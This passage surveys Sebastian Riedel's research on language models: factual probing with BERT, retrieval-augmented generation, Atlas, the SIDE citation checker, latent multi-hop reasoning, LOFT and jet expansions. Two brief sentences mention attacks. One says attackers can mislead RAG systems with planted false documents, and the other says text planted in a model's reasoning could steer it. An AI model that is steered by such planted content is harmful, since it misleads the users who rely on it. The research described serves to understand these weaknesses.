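| One-to-one, such as capitals | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| Many-to-one, such as native language | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| Many-to-many, such as diplomatic relations | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.3 |
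| Common sense, such as what birds have | 11,458 | 4.8 | not tested | 19.2 |

The one-to-one, many-to-one and many-to-many facts came from 41 relations in Wikidata, a public knowledge base. Over all 41, BERT-large scored 32.3% even without any text to search, against 33.8% for the extractor. BERT's best result, 74.5%, covers only two relations. On 305 questions from a reading test, BERT-large got 17.4% right, compared with 37.5% for DrQA, a program that searched Wikipedia. The gap was much smaller when a correct answer anywhere in the top ten counted (57.1% against 63.5%).

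These scores do not directly measure how many facts a model has learned, partly because some answers are easy to guess. On the 41 relations, always giving each relation's most common answer scored 22.0%, about two-thirds of BERT's score. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), models like BERT often give much the same answer even when the subject is removed from the sentence. Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT might have learned only which words tend to occur together.

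The scores also depend on wording. Petroni and colleagues used one sentence per relation and found that other phrasings could do better or worse, so they called their results a lower bound on how many facts the models had learned. Later researchers raised BERT's scores by trying a wider range of phrasings, as *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes. Poor wording can lower a score by hiding facts that a model has learned, but lucky guesses can raise it by crediting the model with facts it hasn't learned. The scores are therefore a lower bound only on how many questions a model can answer, not on how many facts it has learned.

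*Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) concluded that language models were not a suitable replacement for knowledge bases but could help people extend and maintain them. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that, even in newer models, the phrasing of a question can substantially change how much a model relies on memorised facts when the prompt contradicts them.

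Riedel was again the last of seven authors on a follow-up, *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020). The team paired a language model with an ordinary search system, without training either for the task. Giving BERT relevant passages along with the question raised its scores considerably. The paper reportedly won the best paper award at AKBC 2020, a conference on building knowledge bases automatically.

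### Retrieval-augmented generation

The next step was to train a language model to use search results. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced a method for this, known as RAG. Riedel was the eleventh of its twelve authors. Google's REALM had already trained a language model and a search component together, but it could only copy answers from the text, while RAG could write its own.

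The system had two parts. The retriever searched 21 million passages of 100 words each from Wikipedia. It turned the question and every passage into embeddings and ranked the passages by their dot product with the question, the same operation that universal schema had used to score facts. The generator was BART, a language model with 400 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It took the question together with each of the top five or ten passages and wrote an answer.

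Let x be the question, z a passage and y a possible answer. The probability of the answer is a sum over the retrieved passages:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the probability the retriever assigns to the passage, and the second is the probability the generator assigns to the answer given that passage. RAG adds up the support from every passage, whereas the neural theorem prover kept only its best proof.

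For example, suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the retriever returns two passages. It gives a passage about Canberra a probability of 0.7 and one about Sydney 0.3. After reading the first, the generator gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.05. After reading the second, it gives "Canberra" 0.2 and "Sydney" 0.7. The totals are:

- Canberra: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69
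- Sydney: 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.245

The same sum lets the retriever learn from questions and answers, without anyone marking which passages are useful. If the correct answer is "Canberra", the program can raise that answer's total by giving the first passage more weight. Changing the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 raises the total from 0.69 to 0.76. The retriever had, however, learned from marked passages before this training began.

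A second version of RAG computes the sum separately for each word, so one answer can draw on several passages. When it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, it gave most weight to one passage at the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises* and to another at the start of *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first word of each title, the weights evened out, apparently because BART had memorised the rest.

The next table shows the percentage of questions that each system answered exactly right. T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, answered without retrieving any passages. DPR, an earlier system, used the same kind of retriever as RAG but copied its answers from the retrieved passages. The RAG column gives the better of the two versions.

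| Question set | T5 | DPR | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 36.6 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| TriviaQA, standard test | not reported | 57.9 | 56.8 |
| WebQuestions | 44.7 | 41.1 | 45.5 |
| CuratedTrec | not reported | 50.6 | 52.2 |

RAG thus beat a far larger model that retrieved no documents, but its lead over DPR was small, and it was slightly behind DPR on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, RAG was right 11.8% of the time even when none of its passages contained the answer. A system that copies answers from the passages would get all of those questions wrong. People also compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, and judged RAG's clue more factual than BART's in 42.7% of pairs and BART's more factual in 7.1%.

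The researchers also tested whether they could update the system's knowledge by replacing its documents. They asked it about 82 offices, such as president of Peru, whose holder had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, RAG named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with a 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the year did not match, its accuracy was 12% or lower. BART on its own would have needed more training to update its knowledge.

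RAG has since become a standard way to give language models outside information, as *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes, though models that can read very long inputs are now an alternative. Some later versions of RAG correct poor search results or adapt the search to the difficulty of the question. Researchers have also shown how attackers can mislead RAG systems by planting false documents. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (2026) cites examples of these versions and attacks.

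### Atlas: learning from 64 examples

RAG had learned from large sets of questions and answers. By 2022, very large language models could learn a task from a few examples, but it was unclear whether this required memorising so many facts. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a smaller model could also learn from a few examples if it looked facts up. Riedel was the ninth of ten authors at what was now Meta AI.

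Atlas retrieved 20 passages for each question. Its language model, a version of T5, processed each passage separately with the question, then used all the results to write one answer. This let it combine evidence from different passages with less computation than reading them as one long text would require.

Before it was trained on questions, Atlas learned to fill gaps in ordinary text using retrieved passages. The language model's predictions during this stage also trained the retriever, which learned to rank a passage higher if it made the correct words more probable.

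With 64 training examples, Atlas answered 42.4% of Natural Questions correctly, almost three points more than Google's PaLM. Atlas had 11 billion parameters to PaLM's 540 billion, though this size comparison somewhat favours Atlas because it leaves out the hundreds of millions of passages Atlas could search. Trained on the full set of questions and searching only Wikipedia, Atlas reached 64.0%, eight points above the previous best.

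Tests on a version with 3 billion parameters show where the gain came from. After 64 examples, it scored:

- 6.5% without retrieval
- 9.0% with retrieval but no joint practice beforehand
- 39.9% after practising with a retriever that stayed fixed
- 45.0% after the retriever had learned too

Access to documents therefore helped little by itself. Most of the improvement came from teaching the language model how to use them. With 1,024 examples, training the retriever during practice no longer helped on these questions (44.9%, against 45.3% with a fixed retriever).

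### Finding better citations for Wikipedia

The last of these projects took up the 2014 suggestion that a program could help people check claims by finding sources. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) presents SIDE, a system that looks for Wikipedia citations that do not support their claims and suggests replacements. Riedel was the last of thirteen authors. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023.

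SIDE works in three steps:

1. It searches 134 million web pages for possible sources, using both keywords and embeddings. The query includes the text before the citation and the title of the article.
2. A second model scores how well each passage supports the claim. The score of a source is that of its best passage.
3. If a new source scores higher than the existing citation, SIDE recommends it.

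The researchers trained SIDE on millions of existing Wikipedia citations to rank the source that editors had chosen above other search results. Some of those citations were bad, which is the problem SIDE was meant to solve, but enough were good for it to learn from them. In tests, it ranked the editors' source first nearly half the time. It could also recognise citations that editors had marked as failing to support a claim. At a threshold where it caught 15% of these, about 90% of the citations it flagged were ones editors had marked.

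To test the recommendations, the researchers showed paid volunteers pairs of sources without revealing which one came from Wikipedia. For the tenth of citations that SIDE ranked weakest, the volunteers preferred its suggestion 70% of the time. However, they often disagreed with one another, and they saw only one passage from each source. The researchers then examined more closely 136 citations in which the volunteers had found no evidence. About 41% contained none, but 30% fully supported the claim somewhere in their text.

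In a smaller test, Wikipedia users could read the full sources. They chose SIDE's suggestion in 26% of cases and the existing citation in 16%, and often found neither suitable. The paper's statement that SIDE's suggestions received over 60% more preferences than existing citations is based on this test, which collected only 106 judgements from 43 people.

SIDE covered only English text and web pages, so it could not check citations to books. It also assumed that the claims were true. If it found no good source, the claim might be false or the evidence might be missing from its collection, so an editor still had to decide.

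## Google DeepMind: what language models can work out internally, and Riedel's current role

Riedel moved from Meta to Google DeepMind between 2022 and early 2024. The 2022 Atlas paper lists him at Meta AI, and *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya et al., February 2024) lists him at both Google DeepMind and UCL. Google's reports on its Gemini language models also list him among their many contributors, though this does not show what he worked on.

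At Facebook, Riedel and his colleagues had tested whether a language model could recall single facts. The 2024 study tested whether a model could combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step, an ability researchers call latent multi-hop reasoning. Sohee Yang was the first author, and the last two were Mor Geva (Tel Aviv University and Google Research) and Riedel.

### Looking for the hidden fact

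The study's main example is the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete it by reasoning, a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder (the first hop) and then recall that his mother was Lula (the second hop). In WikiHop, the documents supplied the facts to combine, but here the model has to recall both from training.

A correct answer would not prove that the model had combined the facts, because it might have memorised the answer as a separate fact. This matters for correcting a model. Correcting one fact also corrects the answers that depend on it if the model combines facts, but not if it has memorised each answer separately.

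Yang and colleagues therefore examined the model's internal activity. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). For the first hop, they took a given layer's list for the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and put it through the model's output step, which normally turns the last layer's numbers into probabilities for the next token. They used the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" to measure how strongly that layer recalled him.

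They then changed the description to "the singer of 'Thriller'" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", neither of which refers to Stevie Wonder. If his name was more probable with the original description, they counted this as evidence of the first hop. That would happen half the time by chance.

For the second hop, they adjusted the layer's numbers slightly to strengthen the recall of Stevie Wonder. They then checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave to the direct prompt, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Let pᵢ be the probability of token i after the direct prompt, and qᵢ its probability after the indirect one. The similarity of the two answers is:

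consistency = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

In an invented example with only two possible answers, the model gives "Lula" a probability of 0.8 after the direct prompt and 0.5 after the indirect prompt, so the consistency is −0.80. If the adjustment raises the probability after the indirect prompt to 0.6, the consistency rises to −0.68, which counts as evidence of the second hop. The measure doesn't depend on the correct answer, so it works even if the model has learned the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother.

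The researchers tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on 45,595 prompts of 52 types. The table gives the percentage of prompts that showed evidence of each hop, at whichever layer gave the strongest result. Chance is 50%.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with another song | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| First hop, compared with another relation | 63 | 64 | 76 |
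| Second hop | 64 | 65 | 61 |

Larger models were better at identifying the singer but no better at using that information. In the smallest model, both hops appeared together for 46% of prompts when the comparison was with another song, compared with 25% expected by chance. That rate did not improve with model size.

The averages combine types of prompt with very different results. For prompts asking for the president of the country with a given national anthem, the first hop appeared in 87% to 100% of cases and the second in 82% to 89%, depending on the model and the comparison.

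These figures show how often a measurement moved in the expected direction, not the share of answers that were right. The method followed only one possible route through the model, one layer at a time, so it may have missed some of the reasoning.

The order of the layers may explain part of the weakness in the second hop. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, reports that early layers tend to identify the middle fact and later layers use it. If a model identifies Stevie Wonder too late, the layers that could have supplied his mother's name have already run.

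Biran and colleagues tested this explanation in 2024 by copying numbers from a late layer back into an earlier one. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that this corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. A model that writes out "Stevie Wonder" before answering avoids the problem, because the name then passes through all the layers again.

### Questions without shortcuts

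*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), the follow-up by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, measured whether models gave the right answers. Their example is naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The middle fact is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model could answer correctly without working out the year, because it may have seen Johansson and the United States in the same texts, or because the United States is a good guess.

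The researchers therefore removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text, as well as questions that models might answer correctly by guessing. They also counted only questions for which a model could recall both facts separately. On the remaining questions, the best models answered 80% correctly when the middle fact was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

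Models formed an internal representation of the middle fact more often on the types of question they answered well, which partly explains the difference in results. This shows where the process fails for years, but not why countries are easier. A possible reason is that texts often use a country to link other things, such as a city and a currency, but seldom use a year that way.

An experiment with small models makes this more plausible. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on descriptions of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered about 97% of questions about single facts, but almost none that required combining facts, such as questions about the birthday of someone's friend.

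The researchers then added combined facts about some of the people to the training text. With the best mixture, the models correctly answered 76% to 78% of combined questions about people in that group who had not appeared in the practice questions. Accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1% to 2%. The models had apparently learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. However, the largest model had only 774 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial models.

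### Newer models

Large models had become much better at this by January 2026. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. A model has to answer immediately, after working out that the age is 86 and that element 86 is radon. Many of the middle facts were numbers or years, and the year questions had been the hardest in the 2025 study.

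Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-step questions correctly. When Greenblatt placed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, its accuracy rose to 60%, although they contained no useful information. The same addition raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 from 17% to 31%. The older GPT-4 reached at most 9.7%. With the extra numbers, Gemini answered 34% of three-step questions correctly, but every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

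The rise from 5% to 60% exaggerates the progress, because the two studies used different questions. The comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence, because it uses the same test for both models. Gemini's score is somewhat uncertain, because its written reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, and estimated a slightly under 10% chance that undetected reasoning had greatly inflated the results. Even so, the results suggest that the weak second hop in Llama 2 was not a fixed limit of this kind of model, though Yang and colleagues had thought it might be.

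Brauer and colleagues studied what happens inside models as they process such extra text. They gave two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions followed by meaningless dots or counting. The added text raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% on questions such as "What is the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana?"

They read the models' activity with the same kind of output step that the 2024 study had used for the first hop. When a model had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, for example, the two numbers appeared at different dots and their sum appeared just before the answer. When a model got such a question wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing. In the Llama 2 results, too, recall worked better than the step that used the recalled fact.

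Across four kinds of task, Brauer and colleagues recovered the hidden intermediate values 82% to 94% of the time. They also copied the activity at the dots from one question to another. In a test that combined one recalled fact with an addition, the model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, so this activity affects the answer but doesn't fully determine it.

Smaller models still struggle, even when the prompt states every fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question. The best models, with 8 billion parameters, scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared after the researchers added 500 tokens of other text.

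Whether a model can combine facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts they had learned in extra training, but could sometimes combine one such fact with a real one.

### Recovering from bad reasoning

Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they don't have to do every step internally. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that reasoning goes wrong. Riedel took part only as an adviser.

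The researchers prepared four kinds of unhelpful reasoning:

- rambling that contained nothing about the problem
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- an attempt at the right question that contained mistakes and reached a wrong answer

The researchers first asked models whether a given piece of reasoning was helpful. Then they inserted the same text at the start of a model's own reasoning and let the model continue. The main tests used five versions of DeepSeek's R1-Distill, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on problems in mathematics, science and programming.

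Most models easily recognised rambling and unrelated reasoning but had much more trouble spotting mistaken solutions. Recovering from inserted text was harder than recognising it. Without inserted text, every model solved more than 70% of the problems on average. All four kinds of text lowered accuracy, with a relative drop of 92% in the worst case.

Larger models were not always better at recovering. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of some unrelated reasoning, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. In 28 of the 30 failures they examined from the largest model, it continued with the unrelated question. In 29, it rechecked its work, but it checked steps within the wrong problem and did not identify that it was solving the wrong one.

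Telling the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text helped most with mistaken solutions and altered questions, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points, but accuracy in those cases still reached at most about half its normal level. The same weakness could let an attacker influence a model by planting text in its reasoning.

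The study does not show how often models make such mistakes on their own, because the researchers supplied the bad reasoning. They also could not test leading closed models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, because the developers did not let users edit the models' reasoning.

### LOFT: reading everything instead of searching

RAG, which Riedel had worked on at Facebook, retrieved only five or ten passages per question. By 2024, some models could read hundreds of passages at once and might no longer need a separate search system. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of tests for this, called LOFT. Riedel was the sixteenth of the paper's nineteen authors.

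LOFT puts an entire collection of numbered passages into the prompt, followed by a few worked examples and the question. Its 35 datasets cover text, images, video and speech, and its largest collections come to a million tokens. The main comparison used collections of up to 128,000 tokens, or 883 passages for Natural Questions. The table compares Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no special training for these tasks, with systems built for each one. Scores run from 0 to 1.

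| Task | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Finding text passages | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Finding images and videos | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Finding speech recordings | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Answering questions from passages | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Answering questions about databases | 0.38 | 0.65 |

Gemini thus matched or beat the specialised systems except on databases, where a question may require combining many records. Its overall score for answering questions from passages was close to theirs, but it did better on Natural Questions (0.84 against 0.71) and worse on QAMPARI (0.44 against 0.55), whose questions have several answers.

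These results do not show that long prompts can replace search in general. RAG searched more than 20,000 times as many passages as the 883 here. LOFT's collections also contained only the passages needed for the test questions and random others, which are probably easier to rule out than the near-misses in a real search. Gemini found text less reliably as the collections grew towards a million tokens, and when the relevant passage was near the end of the prompt.

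The outcome also depends on the model. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) reports the same kind of comparison for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 12 of LOFT's text datasets. A simple search system did better than having the model read the whole collection on ten datasets and tied on one.

Processing a million tokens is slow and expensive, but because LOFT puts the question last, a model can process the collection once and reuse the result for later questions.

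### Decomposing a model's computation

Riedel continued to study how language models work internally in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, which ML Anthology's *Riedel, Sebastian* page lists for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. He wrote it with Yihong Chen, Xiangxiang Xu, Luca Franceschi and his WikiHop co-author Pontus Stenetorp.

The method separates the routes by which information passes through a model. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer takes as input. If the total is a + b and the next layer computes a function f, then f(a + b) usually does not split into one part due to a and another due to b. Jets, which generalise a standard way of approximating functions in calculus, provide an approximate split.

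*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024), apparently an earlier version of the paper, describes three uses for its method: following how a model processes one example, studying a chosen route through the model's layers, and extracting short word sequences that summarise associations across the whole model. It applies the method to several families of open models, including GPT-2 and Llama. Work on the first use ran on a single laptop, while the main experiments needed 128 servers.

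### Current role

Profiles from mid-2026 describe Riedel as a researcher at Google DeepMind and an honorary professor at UCL, a title usually given to people whose main job is elsewhere. The profiles predate a change in Google DeepMind's leadership that August, so they don't show whether he still held both positions at the end of the year. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the abilities or risks of AI since leaving Meta, apart from the findings in his research papers.
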